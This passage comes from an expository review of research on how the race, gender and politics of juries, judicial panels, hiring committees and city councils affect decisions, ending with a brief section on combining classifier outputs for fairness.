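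Modern evidence on gender is narrower. In *The Effect of Owngender Juries on Conviction Rates*, Hoekstra and Street studied two large Florida counties. They relied on the random order of the list of potential jurors, since people near the top are more likely to serve. Raising the expected share of jurors of the defendant's gender by about 10 percentage points lowered convictions on drug charges by 18 points. They found no evidence of an effect on other charges. On a six-person jury, 10 percentage points is 0.6 of a juror, so the drug result is surprisingly large. A significant effect in only one of several categories is also more likely to be due to chance.

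### Party politics in a Swedish court

Sweden offers a cleaner test of the effect of outlook, rather than race or gender. A professional judge decides serious criminal cases with three lay judges, whom political parties nominate in proportion to their local strength. All four votes count equally, and a majority can convict. Lay judges in Gothenburg receive their court dates long before anyone knows which cases will come up, and learn their case only when they arrive. Lawyers cannot challenge them as they can American jurors.

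In *Politics in the Courtroom*, Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2015) collected the cases of 1,152 defendants from 2009 to 2012. They ran 40 tests for a relationship between the lay judges and the cases, and two were significant at the 5 percent level, the number expected by chance. A lay judge from the Sweden Democrats, a far-right party opposed to immigration, made no difference to convictions overall. But when the defendant had an Arabic-sounding name, the share of charges ending in conviction was 17 percentage points higher with a Sweden Democrat on the panel. A lay judge from the Left Party, which describes itself as feminist, raised that share by 14 points in cases with a female victim.

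The first of these estimates is based on few defendants. Sweden Democrats sat in 9 percent of the cases and 22 percent of defendants had Arabic-sounding names, so with random assignment only about 23 defendants with such names would have had a Sweden Democrat hearing their case. The estimate is statistically significant, but a few different verdicts would change it noticeably.

The finding suggests that variety of outlook does not produce fairness by itself. Panels that gained a Sweden Democrat often became more politically varied, and they treated defendants with Arabic-sounding names more harshly. This fits the invented panels in the section on mathematical models, where the gap depended on the members' average lean. The Left Party effect came mainly from panels where most of the lay judges were already on the left.

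Swedish courts record dissents, so the researchers could study how lay judges influenced each other. They followed the same people as they sat with different colleagues and found that centrists moved towards whichever far-left (Left Party) or far-right (Sweden Democrat) member was present. Some of this movement didn't affect the verdict, because a lay judge who is going to be outvoted may join the majority to make the decision unanimous. To estimate how much did, the researchers simulated the verdicts that would have resulted if the judges hadn't influenced each other. Most of the effect on verdicts came from the far-left and far-right members' own votes. At least a third of the Left Party members' influence on colleagues also changed verdicts, compared with almost none of the Sweden Democrats'.

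### The luck of the draw

Race, gender and party are only rough guides to what a juror thinks. Kostyshak and Sukhatme tried to measure everything lawyers notice about the people in a pool, including attitudes that no court record contains. They studied trials from 2015 to 2017 in a large, racially diverse Florida county and counted the peremptory challenges the defence used. A lawyer who uses every challenge probably wanted to remove more people, while one who stops with a single challenge left was presumably content with those who remained. If the cases are otherwise alike, the defendant whose lawyer used every challenge had worse luck in the jury pool.

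Defendants whose lawyers ran out of challenges fared worse. This result came from Black defendants, whose conviction rate was about 19 percentage points higher when their lawyers ran out. The main weakness is that lawyers with difficult cases might worry more about every juror and so use more challenges. The researchers therefore controlled for the type and strength of the evidence, the defendant's record, the lawyers' experience and the judge. The estimate changed little in most of these checks, but it remains less secure than one based directly on a random draw.

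It also changed little when they allowed for the race, gender, age, income and party of the people in the pool. This suggests that jurors who share these traits still differ in ways that affect verdicts, and that much of the luck would remain even if juries matched the population by race. Kostyshak and Sukhatme propose giving both sides more challenges, so that fewer defendants are stuck with an unfavourable draw. But prosecutors would get more challenges too, and Flanagan found that their challenges raised the conviction rate for Black men in North Carolina.

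### Where the trial studies agree

In all of these courts, some verdicts depended on who decided the case. The effects tended to appear for particular defendants or victims but not in the overall conviction rate. In London, higher conviction rates for some crimes offset lower ones for others, and the Sweden Democrats made a difference only for certain groups of defendants. A study that finds no effect of composition on the overall conviction rate may therefore have missed an effect on fairness. However, researchers who test many subgroups risk finding an effect in one of them by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the Florida result, because Black versus white defendants is the most obvious comparison to make.

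More than one team has also found that Black defendants do worse, relative to white ones, when the jury pool is whiter. This pattern appears in Flanagan's North Carolina data and the Florida study, and the Texas results show a similar one for neighbourhoods. When Black people joined the pool, convictions of white defendants rose in Florida but fell in North Carolina. A more mixed pool seems to help Black defendants in both states, but only the Florida study directly estimates that it closed the gap with white defendants.

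## Panels of judges: votes, sentences and public trust

Unlike jurors, who vote in secret and serve for a few days, judges sign their votes and decide many cases with different colleagues. Researchers can therefore see more directly whether a colleague's race or gender affects how a judge votes. Judges also have legal training and must give reasons, which might leave less room for such influence.

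Most of this research concerns the federal Courts of Appeals in the United States, which review the decisions of trial courts. A panel of three judges hears each appeal and decides by majority, so a judge who disagrees with both colleagues can write a dissent but can't block the decision, as a lone juror can under a unanimity rule. *Racial Diversity and Judicial Influence on Appellate Courts* (Kastellec 2013) reports that 14 of the 154 active appeals judges in 2008 were Black, so Black judges are nearly always outnumbered on a panel. Unless the other two judges split, a Black judge can change the outcome only through a panel effect, a change in how a judge votes caused by who else is on the panel.

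### Drawing a panel

Circuits assign judges to panels by rotation, which lawyers call a wheel, rather than matching them to cases. If the rotation is effectively random, it creates a natural experiment like the one with Florida's jury pools, and any difference in how men vote when a woman is on the panel is due to the panel's makeup.

The wheel does not assign judges entirely at random. Kastellec notes that judges in some circuits can trade places, and that a case needing another hearing may go back to its original panel. A larger problem is that the wheel only mixes judges within a circuit. Suppose that men in one circuit side with the claimant in half of discrimination cases, whoever sits with them, and that half of that circuit's panels include a woman. In a second circuit, men side with the claimant in a fifth of cases, and a tenth of the panels include a woman. If each circuit has 100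 panels, men on the 60 mixed panels side with the claimant 45 percent of the time, and men on the 140 all-male panels do so 31 percent of the time. The 14-point difference looks like a panel effect, but it arises only because the circuit where men side with claimants more often also has more mixed panels.

### A woman on the panel

Boyd, Epstein and Martin (2010), in *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging*, studied appeals in 13 areas of law, including abortion, capital punishment, disability and environmental protection. More than 30 earlier studies had compared male and female judges. By Boyd and colleagues' count, about a third found clear effects, a third had mixed results and a third found no effect. They compared four theories that predict different patterns.

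| Theory | Do women and men vote differently? | Do men vote differently beside a woman? |
|---|---|---|
| Women have a distinct outlook on society | Yes, in most areas of law | No |
| Women judges represent women's interests | Yes, on issues that concern women | No |
| Women have useful experience that men lack | Yes, where the experience is relevant | Yes, in the same cases |
| Legal training makes all judges alike | No | No |

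Women on the appeals courts were more liberal than men on average, so in a simple comparison, differences due to politics could look like differences due to gender. The researchers therefore matched each vote with one by a judge of similar ideology and background, in a case from the same year where the lower court had ruled the same way. After this matching, the apparent differences between men and women in disability and death penalty cases disappeared.

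They found consistent effects in only one area, sex discrimination in employment. Women were about 10 percentage points more likely than men to vote for the person alleging discrimination. Men were 12 to 14 points more likely to do so when a woman sat on the panel with them. This fits the third theory, since most women who became federal judges had worked for years in a profession dominated by men.

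The paper's unadjusted estimates imply that men voted for the claimant about 30 percent of the time on all-male panels and 43 percent of the time on mixed ones. Women voted for the claimant 44 percent of the time, so most of the difference between men and women came from all-male panels.

A single positive result among 13 calls for caution, because even if gender made no difference anywhere, there would be about an even chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level. The panel effect is nearly four times its standard error, which is too large to attribute to chance if every vote is separate evidence. But judges on the same panel usually vote together, and the published standard error appears to ignore this. If they always voted together, the effect would be about 2.6 times its standard error, which would be much less convincing after 13 attempts.

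The true effect could also be larger than the estimate. Boyd and colleagues point out that an employer who learns that a woman is on the panel may settle, which would remove some of the cases where she would have made a difference.

Matching took the circuit into account but did not require both votes to come from the same one. Erikson (2022), in *Appellate court assignments as a natural experiment*, reanalysed the data, comparing mixed panels only with all-male panels from the same circuit and period. The effect was about the same size, so differences between circuits of the kind in the example above do not explain it. This analysis was better, but it used the same cases. Other researchers have found similar effects in federal appeals. Kastellec also mentions a study of a larger set of sexual harassment cases that found gender differences where Boyd and colleagues had found none.

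### A Black colleague in affirmative action cases

Kastellec studied whether the race of a judge's colleagues on a panel affected the judge's vote in 182 appeals between 1971 and 2008. Each concerned whether an affirmative action program, such as a preference for Black applicants in hiring or admissions, violated the Constitution. Black judges voted to uphold the whole program 94 percent of the time. Other judges did so 53 percent of the time when no Black judge was on the panel and 81 percent of the time when one was. Kastellec puts the effect of a Black colleague at about 20 percentage points in the introduction, but at 25 to 30 in the results section, based on statistical models.

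Panels without a Black judge upheld 53 percent of the programs, and panels with at least one upheld 90 percent. A Black judge's own vote can explain only part of this 37-point difference. If the other two judges each voted to uphold 53 percent of the time, independently, adding a judge who did so 94 percent of the time would produce a majority to uphold in about 75 percent of cases. Since judges on a panel tend to agree, the third vote would be decisive less often than this calculation assumes. If the cases were otherwise alike, much of the difference must therefore come from colleagues who changed their votes.

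The evidence comes from few cases. Only 30 of the 182 panels had a Black judge, and the 32 votes by Black judges came from 18 people. Nine in ten of those votes came from Democratic appointees, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of a Black Republican appointee.

### Why colleagues change their votes

A judge might vote differently beside a woman or a Black colleague for several reasons:

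- Information. The colleague may know something relevant or make an argument that the others would not have thought of.
- Deference. Dissenting takes work and can strain relations, so a judge without strong views may go along with one who has them.
- Bargaining. Judges may give way on one point, or in one case, in return for support on another.
- Threat of dissent. A dissent can draw the attention of a higher court, so the majority may make concessions to avoid one.
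- Presence. Sitting with the colleague may make a judge think differently about a case before anyone has argued or voted.

The pattern Boyd and colleagues found is consistent with men learning from a female colleague, but also with men deferring to her. If men go along with a woman who has a strong view, their votes will change only in areas where women's views differ from theirs, and sex discrimination was the only such area. The matching accounted for the men's ideology but not the woman's, so the men may also have been responding to a colleague's liberal views rather than her sex. In that case, though, their votes should also have changed in other politically divisive areas.

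Erikson's reanalysis provides better evidence. It found that when a judge sided with a female claimant, male colleagues were more likely to follow if that judge was a woman. The burden of writing or facing a dissent does not depend on the dissenter's gender, so it would not explain this difference. Men may have found women more credible on this subject, as in Boyd and colleagues' account of how information influences judges.

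Kastellec examined the votes of Republican appointees who were not Black, since they were the least likely to uphold affirmative action.

| Other two judges on the panel | Votes to uphold by Republican appointees who were not Black |
|---|---|
| Two Republicans, neither Black | 36% |
| One Republican and one Democrat, neither Black | About the same |
| Two Democrats, neither Black | 67% |
| One Black Democrat and one Democrat who was not Black | 80% |
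| One Black Democrat and one Republican who was not Black | 86% |

Any Democrat could threaten to dissent or offer a bargain, yet a single non-Black Democrat made almost no difference. One Black Democrat apparently had more influence than two non-Black Democrats, although the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p < 0.07). Kastellec concludes that the effect comes from deliberation or a Black colleague's presence, and not from that colleague's vote alone. This is reasonable but not certain, because Black judges may have felt more strongly about these cases and been readier to dissent or bargain over them, so their threats may have had more effect.

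Judges discuss cases in private, so court records cannot show whether they influence colleagues by what they say or just by being present. Justice Thurgood Marshall, whose opinion in *Peters v. Kiff* opened this subject, said in remarks quoted by Kastellec that the other justices had known nothing about Black people before he arrived. This suggests that he gave them information. Justice Antonin Scalia thought that Marshall "could be a persuasive force just by sitting there." Sommers's mock-jury study gives some support to Scalia's view, since white people on mixed juries voted differently from those on all-white juries before anybody had spoken.

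### Arab judges in Israeli appeals

*Descriptive Representation and Judicial Outcomes in Multiethnic Societies* (2016) extended the research from discrimination and affirmative action, where a judge's background has an obvious bearing, to ordinary criminal appeals in Israel. Arab defendants received more lenient punishments from panels with at least one Arab judge than from all-Jewish panels. Incarceration fell by 14 to 20 percent and prison sentencing by 15 to 26 percent. The panel's ethnic composition made no difference for Jewish defendants.

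This leniency would narrow a gap in outcomes if all-Jewish panels were harsher on Arab defendants than on Jewish ones, but it would create a gap if those panels treated both groups alike. The comparison also assumes that courts assign cases to panels at random. *How would Judges Compose Judicial Panels?* found signs that justices of Israel's Supreme Court choose panel members strategically when they can. The panels in the criminal appeals may still have been random, but this finding is a reason to test the assumption in each court.

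### Trial judges and their colleagues

Most criminal defendants never come before a panel and are sentenced by a single judge. Harris (2024), in *Can Racial Diversity among Judges Affect Sentencing Outcomes?*, examined whether that judge's colleagues still influence the sentence, using about 431,000 felony cases from Cook County, Illinois, between 1995 and 2013. Most of the county's felony judges work in one Chicago courthouse. They have separate courtrooms but meet in hallways and at training sessions, and may ask each other for advice.

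The share of Black judges in the Chicago courthouse varied from 8 to 22.5 percent. As this share rose, white judges became less likely to send Black defendants to prison or jail. The table gives the predictions of Harris's model for cases before white judges.

| Black share of judges | Black defendants incarcerated | White defendants incarcerated | Outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 52.7% | 34.2% | 18.5 points |
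| 22.5% | 47.6% | 36.8% | 10.8 points |

Harris describes this as a narrowing of up to 7 percentage points, though the rounded predictions give a slightly larger figure. About two-thirds of the change comes from greater leniency towards Black defendants and the rest from harsher treatment of white defendants, but the increase in harshness is not statistically significant. Black judges did not clearly change their sentencing as they gained Black colleagues, and the size of the gap in a judge's sentences was unrelated to the judge's race.

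The Chicago court assigned cases to judges at random, but the mix of judges, which changed from year to year, was not random. The study therefore in effect compares 19 years, however many cases each contains. The gap could have narrowed because prosecutors brought different kinds of cases against Black defendants in the years with more Black judges. Harris allowed for a steady trend over time, the seriousness of the offence and differences between individual judges, but those adjustments would not remove every such change. A separate analysis of Harris County, Texas, supported the main result.

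Harris also looked at two suburban courthouses, where white judges rarely met the Black judges who worked in Chicago. There, the share of Black judges was not significantly related to sentencing, as one would expect if judges influence each other only through contact. But the margins of error in the suburbs were more than four times as wide as in Chicago, so an effect as large as Chicago's could have gone undetected.

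The details of this result are hard to explain. White judges with many Black colleagues on their floor appeared to be harsher on Black defendants. If white judges feared looking prejudiced, they should have been most careful when Black colleagues worked on the same floor, so Harris takes the finding as evidence against social pressure. Harris suggests that white judges learned from their colleagues or became more aware of racism in the system. But judges on the same floor presumably also have the most opportunities to learn from one another, so the finding fits that explanation poorly too. Harris proposes interviews and experiments to find out what judges talk about. On some hiring committees, adding women worked against female candidates, which is further evidence of a backlash.

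### What appointment does to the comparison

Copus, Hübert and Pellaton (2024) reached an apparently contrary conclusion in *Trading Diversity?*, where they compared women and judges of colour with white men appointed by presidents of the same party. They studied 264,889 civil rights lawsuits in 20 federal trial courts, which assign each case to one judge at random.

Among Democratic appointees, the judge's sex and race made no statistically significant difference to how cases ended. Among Republican appointees, cases before women and judges of colour were 2.2 percentage points less likely to settle and 1.2 points more likely to end in a win for the defendant, usually an organisation or government accused of violating someone's rights. These effects are small, but slightly larger than the difference between Republican and Democratic appointees as a whole. Many civil rights suits are so weak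 that they would fail before any judge, so the effects are probably larger in cases that could go either way. A smaller set of cases from every federal trial court in 2016 and 2017 gave similar results.

The researchers also found no evidence that plaintiffs of colour did better before judges of colour than before white men, or that women did better before female judges than before white men. But they had to guess plaintiffs' race and gender from their names, which is especially unreliable for distinguishing Black from white people, and the errors could hide a modest effect.

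Their explanation is the appointment process. The president nominates federal judges and the Senate confirms them, and most judges in the study needed some support from the other party. If Democratic senators value diversity, they may accept a woman or a person of colour who is more conservative than any white man they would confirm. A Republican president could then get a more conservative judge confirmed by nominating a woman or a person of colour. If Republican senators are indifferent to diversity, a Democratic president has no such opportunity, which would explain why Democratic appointees did not differ. Consistent with this, of the women and judges of colour appointed by Republican presidents, 62 percent were confirmed while Republicans were in the Senate minority, compared with about 49 percent of the white men. But the results would also fit if women and people of colour in the pool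 of Republican candidates were unusually conservative to begin with.

If appointment works this way, controlling for ideology can give a misleading answer. Copus and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. Liberal men rule for plaintiffs 60 percent of the time and liberal women 65 percent, while conservative men do so 25 percent of the time and conservative women 30 percent. Women are therefore five points more favourable to plaintiffs than men of the same ideology. But if 40 percent of the men are liberal and only 20 percent of the women, women rule for plaintiffs 37 percent of the time overall and men 39 percent. A researcher trying to isolate the effect of gender would report the five-point advantage, even though plaintiffs before this bench do slightly worse, on average, with a woman than with a man.

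Other countries choose judges differently, but politics affects who sits on their courts too. Israel's Knesset passed a law that replaces the bar association's two representatives on the judicial selection committee with two people the Knesset chooses. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Arab Representation in the Judiciary is Under Threat* warns that this could reduce the number of Arab judges.

The findings of Copus and colleagues are compatible with Harris's because the two studies made different comparisons. Copus and colleagues compared judges who received cases in the same court division and year, while Harris compared the same court at times when its membership differed. In a hypothetical courthouse, every judge, Black or white, incarcerates half of the Black defendants. Several more Black judges then join, and every judge's rate falls to 45 percent. Comparing judges within any one year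 would show no difference between Black and white judges, even though the rate fell by five percentage points between the two periods. Copus and colleagues say that women and judges of colour may have influenced the white men around them, an effect their method was not designed to detect.

Their result still matters for recruitment, because choosing judges by identity can also change how conservative they are, depending on who does the choosing. Harris's result suggests that looking only at how a new judge votes can miss the effect on the other judges.

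### Judging a changed vote

A judge who votes differently with different colleagues does not necessarily vote more fairly. *Do Judges Favor Own Ethnicity Gender (2021)* describes in-group bias as a greater tendency to rule for people who share an identity with the judge. A woman who votes for a female claimant may be showing this bias, or she may recognise discrimination that men overlook. If her male colleagues vote with her, she may have corrected their mistake or persuaded them to make one. Men on all-male panels may also have been favouring male managers. Boyd's data fit any of these explanations.

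People disagree about what is fair in affirmative action cases. A Black applicant may see a preference as a remedy for past exclusion, while a white applicant who loses a place may see it as discrimination. Kastellec acknowledges that such cases are not suited to measures of "correctness", so nobody can calculate whether mixed panels make fewer errors. But as in the Florida trials, chance affected the outcomes. If the cases were otherwise alike, at least 37 in every 100 would have ended differently with a different kind of panel.

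Harris's result is easier to call an improvement, since courts are supposed to sentence people without regard to race. But the models did not account for defendants' previous convictions, which can justify different sentences. Impartial judges might therefore produce some gap, and 10.8 points could be too large or too small. Previous convictions could explain why the gap narrowed only if they changed along with the mix of judges.

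### Public trust

The remaining standard is whether people accept the court's decisions as fair, which researchers can measure without knowing the right verdict. *Does Descriptive Race Representation Enhance Institutional Legitimacy?* (2010), an experiment by Nancy Scherer and Brett Curry, tested how the share of Black judges affects support for the federal courts. A larger share increased the courts' legitimacy among Black respondents but lowered it among white respondents. The reaction also depended on respondents' ideology.

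In *The Symbolic Benefits of Descriptive and Substantive Representation* (2017), Hayes and Hibbing found a different reaction among white respondents. Their survey experiments described a local committee, not a court, choosing whether to build a school in a mostly white or mostly Black neighbourhood, and randomly set the committee's share of Black members at 10, 25 or 50 percent. Black respondents were most satisfied with an evenly divided committee, wherever it put the school. White respondents also rated the process fairer when the committee was evenly divided, and fairest when such a committee chose the white neighbourhood.

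White respondents may think differently about courts, which are supposed to apply the law rather than represent residents. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so the type of institution may not explain the different results. Either way, a court that recruits more Black judges to gain public trust could gain trust among some people and lose it among others.

In a second experiment, Hayes and Hibbing described a committee choosing between affirmative action in police hiring and a supposedly race-blind plan with stricter tests. Black respondents generally preferred affirmative action, but when a quarter or half of the committee was Black, they supported the race-blind plan just as much. They may reasonably have inferred that Black members had defended their interests and found the plan acceptable. But they knew only who was on the committee, not how much influence those members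 had. In real groups, some members may have less influence than others, as in the corporate-damages juries. That inference could then be wrong, and people might trust a decision that Black members had opposed and failed to change.

In experiments about the federal courts, Chen and Savage found that women wanted to see women on the bench, but having female judges was not enough to maintain women's support. Women's trust rose when courts also protected their interests on issues that mattered to them.

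## Hiring committees and city councils

Finland in 1995, Spain in 2007 and France in 2014 adopted rules requiring academic selection committees to include at least 40 percent women and 40 percent men. Supporters hoped that female evaluators would be less prejudiced against female candidates, or more likely to know them and their work. In two large European studies, a lottery decided which candidates faced which evaluators, so researchers could test whether having more women on a committee helped female candidates succeed.

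### Professors in Italy and Spain

Academics in Italy and Spain who wanted to become associate or full professors first needed a qualification from a national committee in their field. A lottery chose the committee's members from a list of eligible professors. *Does the Gender Composition of Scientific Committees Matter?* (Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva, 2017) covers about 100,000 applications and 8,000 evaluators in these systems.

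| | Italy, 2012–2014 | Spain, 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 69,020 | 31,243 |
| Committees | 184 | 967 |
| Votes needed to qualify | 4 of 5 | Majority of 7 |
| Number who could qualify | No limit | Very few |
| Men who qualified | 38% | 12% |
| Women who qualified | 35% | 11% |
| Effect of one more woman on men's advantage (95% confidence interval) | 0.4 to 3.3 points larger | 0.5 points smaller to 1.0 point larger |

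Differences in publications and other measurable characteristics explained about half of men's advantage. Among comparable candidates, men still had an advantage of about 1.5 points in each country. Adding women to committees did not reduce it. In Italy, the best estimate is that each additional woman increased it by 1.8 points, while all-male committees treated comparable men and women about equally. In Spain, the effect was close to zero. Committees with more women did not choose better candidates either, judging by the candidates' past publications or, in Spain, by their work over the next five years.

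Italy publishes each evaluator's vote, so the researchers could compare how men and women voted. Women were 0.7 points more likely than men on the same committee to vote for a female candidate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But each additional woman lowered male evaluators' support for female candidates, relative to male candidates, by about 1.2 points. Evaluators could discuss candidates before voting, and 86 percent of decisions were unanimous, so a vote may not reflect the evaluator's own opinion. It seems unlikely that the women talked the men into rejecting female candidates, because the women voted for those candidates slightly more often than the men did.

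The idea that women would benefit from professional connections was partly right. Female evaluators were more likely to have worked with female candidates, and having a co-author on the committee raised a candidate's chance of qualifying by 4.7 points in Italy and 12.8 points in Spain. But candidates in a national competition rarely had a co-author on the committee. Bagues and colleagues calculated that in Italy, replacing a man with a woman would raise female candidates' average success rate by only 0.005 points through these connections. Connections might matter more when a single department makes the decision.

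The harm to female candidates appeared mainly when evaluators worked in a different research area from the candidate, and so presumably had to rely more on general impressions. In competitions for full professorships in Spain, however, each additional woman on the committee reduced men's advantage by about 1.7 points. This could reflect prejudice among Spanish men against women in senior posts, but it could also be chance, since the researchers compared many subgroups and found nothing similar in Italy.

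### Entry to the Spanish judiciary

Bagues and Esteve-Volart (2010), in *Can Gender Parity Break the Glass Ceiling?*, studied 51 examinations for Spanish judges, prosecutors, notaries and court secretaries held between 1987 and 2007. About 150,000 candidates appeared before 309 committees of seven to ten members. A lottery assigned candidates to committees but did not choose the evaluators, so committees with more women could have differed in other ways. But allowing for the evaluators' age, rank and experience barely changed the results.

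Each additional woman on a committee reduced women's chances of success by 2.8 percent and increased men's by 3.9 percent, even though the candidates had to recite the law on randomly chosen topics, which seems to leave little room for prejudice. Only about 5 percent of candidates succeeded each year, so the reduction for women was roughly one-seventh of a percentage point.

Men's chances were 16 percent higher with one woman on the committee than with an all-male committee. Adding more women made little difference until they became a majority. Men's chances were then 33 percent higher than with an all-male committee, and women's were 18 percent lower. This last result is less certain because only about 15 committees had a female majority.

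Women lost out because men's marks rose. Among the top successful candidates, men's marks were about 2 points out of 100 higher when women were a minority on the committee and 5 points higher when women were a majority, while women's marks did not change. When there were more qualified candidates than places, the higher marks moved some men ahead of women. When places were left over, the committee's composition had no significant effect on women's success.

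Some later examinations began with a multiple-choice test, which gave the researchers a measure of ability independent of the committee. When the committee had a female majority, men scored 3.86 marks out of 50 higher in the oral stages than women with the same test result. Other committees showed no such difference. If the test is a good guide to ability, the female-majority committees were less accurate as well as less favourable to women. But some people may be better at reciting the law than at answering multiple-choice questions. The researchers had no record of individual votes, so they could not tell whether the female evaluators overrated men or the male evaluators became more generous to them.

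### The French quota

Deschamps (2018), in *Gender Quotas in Hiring Committees*, examined what happened when the French rule took effect in 2015, using data from 455 committees at three universities. Some disciplines, such as biology, already had enough women on their committees, while others, such as mathematics, had to add more. Deschamps compared how women's results changed in the two groups, so that a general change in French hiring would not distort the answer.

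Women's chances of being hired fell in the disciplines that had to add women to their hiring committees. Times Higher Education's *French female recruitment quotas backfire after male 'backlash'* reported Deschamps's estimate that 38 percent more women would have been hired without the quota. The quota lowered women's rankings as much as a drop of four standard deviations in the h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite a person's work. The h-index had only a modest influence on rankings, so the effect was smaller than it may sound. A doctorate from the hiring university counted for more than a one-standard-deviation increase in it.

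This evidence is weaker than evidence from a lottery, because hiring in mathematics and biology might have diverged after 2015 even without the quota. One of Deschamps's simpler analyses looked only at whether a woman ranked first. Its estimate was also negative, but too imprecise to rule out no effect. The published version of *Gender Quotas in Hiring Committees* (Deschamps, 2024) still found a significant fall in women's chances, mainly in committees headed by men. There was little sign that the quota affected how many women applied.

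However, Deschamps cites a 2015 study by De Paola and Scoppa, which found that having at least one woman on a committee helped women win promotion in economics and biology.

### Why adding women might backfire

Researchers have proposed several explanations, which make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Women judge other women more strictly than men do | Women vote for female candidates less often than men on the same committee |
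| Licensing: men on all-male committees take care not to seem sexist, and relax once a woman joins | Men's votes change, mostly when the first woman arrives |
| Threat or backlash: men feel that women are intruding on male territory, or resent a quota | Men's votes change most in male-dominated fields or under a quota |
| Strategic voting: men expect women to favour women, and vote the other way to compensate | Men's votes change even if the women are impartial |
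| Workload: a few senior women have to sit on many committees | Those women's own careers suffer, but men's votes need not change |

The Italian votes count against the idea that women are stricter, at least in that system. But Bagues and Esteve-Volart cite a 1993 study in which Ivy Broder found that female reviewers rated women's grant proposals lower than male reviewers did.

Licensing fits the large effect of the first woman on Spanish judicial committees, but not the further jump when women became a majority. In Italy, the first woman did not seem to matter more than the second. A feeling of threat should have had the strongest effect where women were rarest, but neither lottery study found this. The French results fit this explanation better, since the harm was greatest on committees headed by men. However, resentment of a quota cannot explain the Italian results, because a lottery put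 women on those committees. Deschamps makes a similar point in Stockholm University's *Study Reveals Gender Quotas in Academic Hiring May Hinder Women's Chances*, which also mentions the possibility of strategic voting.

*The Backlash of Gender Quotas* (González and Martínez-Marquina, 2026) showed in an online experiment that quotas can nevertheless cause a backlash of their own. Some recruiters had $7 to divide between two candidates, and earned money if the people they hired did well on a quiz. Others had the same choice but also had to hire an additional woman, for whom they received an extra $5. In the first decision, this requirement increased the share of recruiters who offered nothing to the woman among the original two candidates from 11.9 to 23.1 percent. Requiring recruiters to hire an additional man had no such effect.

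The recruiters penalised a woman only when she had scored lower than the competing man. The backlash came mostly from people who supported diversity policies. They had been more willing than others to hire women voluntarily, but became less willing once they had to hire one. This experiment is only indirect evidence about committees, because the quota applied to the people hired, not to those choosing them.

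Under the workload explanation, committee work leaves senior women less time for research, so a quota could hold back the women it was supposed to help even if it had no effect on the candidates. Sitting on a French hiring committee takes about a week, according to Stockholm University, and mostly does not count towards promotion. Most of the women whom the quota brought onto committees already worked at the hiring university. In its summary of the Italian and Spanish study, the American Economic Association describes quotas as potentially a tax on leading female academics' time.

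### Why courts and selection committees differ

Men on US appeals panels were more likely to side with people alleging sex discrimination when a woman sat with them, but male evaluators in Italy became less favorable to female candidates when a woman was on their committee.

The decision rule may explain part of the contrast. A woman on a panel of three judges needs to persuade only one colleague, while a woman on an Italian committee needed the votes of three others to approve a candidate. In the Spanish judicial examinations, the committee discarded the highest and lowest marks before averaging the rest, so one unusually generous mark had little effect. But these rules explain only why adding a woman might achieve little, not why men would become less favourable to female candidates.

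Hiring committees also differ from courts because their candidates often compete for a limited number of places, whereas a court can rule for every claimant with a good case. This competition explains how higher marks for men harmed women in the judicial examinations. It does not explain the results for professors, because the clearest harm occurred in Italy, where committees could approve as many candidates as they liked. In Spain, where places were scarce, the overall effect was close to zero.

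Professors on a hiring committee may also have more at stake personally than judges do, because they may be choosing a colleague or a rival. About half the members of the French committees came from the hiring university, and the estimated harm there was especially large. However, if concern for their own standing made men hostile to women, the results should have been worst in competitions for full professorships, but in Spain adding women to those committees helped female candidates.

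A simpler possibility is that women on selection committees had little relevant information that men lacked. On the appeals panels, the effect was consistent only in sex discrimination cases, where a female judge's own experience was directly relevant. A woman's experience is less obviously useful for assessing a mathematician's papers or a recital of the civil code. This lack of extra information would explain why including women brought no benefit, but the negative effects still need another explanation, such as licensing.

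### Race and size on city councils

Voters choose city councils, but when an election is extremely close, the winner is almost a matter of chance. *Demographic Composition's Impact on Group Communication and Effectiveness* (Duzett, 2025) used this to study US cities with more than 50,000 people. It looked at contests between a candidate of the council's most common race, which was white in 88 percent of councils, and a candidate of another race. It compared councils where the second candidate narrowly won with those where that candidate narrowly lost.

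Duzett used software to analyse 17,045 transcripts of council meetings. The part that linked elections to later discussions was smaller, covering 7,684 meetings and 203 elections. Meetings of the same council tend to resemble each other, so the number of elections is a better guide to how much evidence there is.

After a candidate of another race narrowly won, the share of meeting time spent on public comments rose by 6.8 percentage points and the share spent on infrastructure legislation by 6.1 points. The share of sentences that the software classed as negative also rose, by 3.9 points from an average of 5.9 percent, an increase of 66 percent. This negative share rose by 7.7 points in councils with fewer than seven members and by 1.6 points in larger ones.

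The other sitting members' vote shares in later elections rose by 6.7 points on large councils, but little or not at all on small ones. Duzett suggests that large groups gain more from new perspectives and suffer less from friction. In a large group, one more person like the existing members adds little, so someone different is relatively more valuable. The meta-analysis of workplace teams discussed earlier found evidence of the friction but not of greater information exchange.

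The transcripts do not identify speakers, so the negative remarks may have come from residents rather than council members. Small councils accounted for most of the increase in both public comments and negativity, which fits that explanation. The software also counted harsh criticism of a policy as negative, such as calling a way of cutting the budget "brutal", though such criticism can be useful. Negativity did not fade during the new member's term, but it fell when the winner was an incumbent from a less common racial group who had beaten a challenger from the most common one. People may therefore have been reacting more to an unfamiliar member than to a mixed council.

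Duzett measured how councils talked and how much support their members won, not whether they treated residents fairly. Council members can gain votes by pleasing most of the city while neglecting a poor neighbourhood. A meeting can also be both angrier and fairer if residents the council used to ignore have started to complain.

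## Combining the outputs of algorithms that do not interact

The algorithms in an ensemble can vote differently, but if a program only counts or averages their outputs, they cannot persuade each other or become more careful because the group is diverse. That rules out the change in white jurors' behavior that explained most of the difference in first votes in Sommers's mock juries. An algorithm trained on unusual data can still add information that the others lack, but only through its own output. People outside the ensemble can adapt to it, for example when job applicants learn what a screening program rewards and rewrite their résumés.

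### Drawing a classifier by lot

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as "accept" and "reject". In *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2017) pointed out that variety disappears when one classifier replaces many human deciders, as when Poland's labour ministry introduced an algorithm to decide who was eligible for benefits. They suggested training several classifiers and picking one at random for each person, as some courts do when they assign cases to judges.

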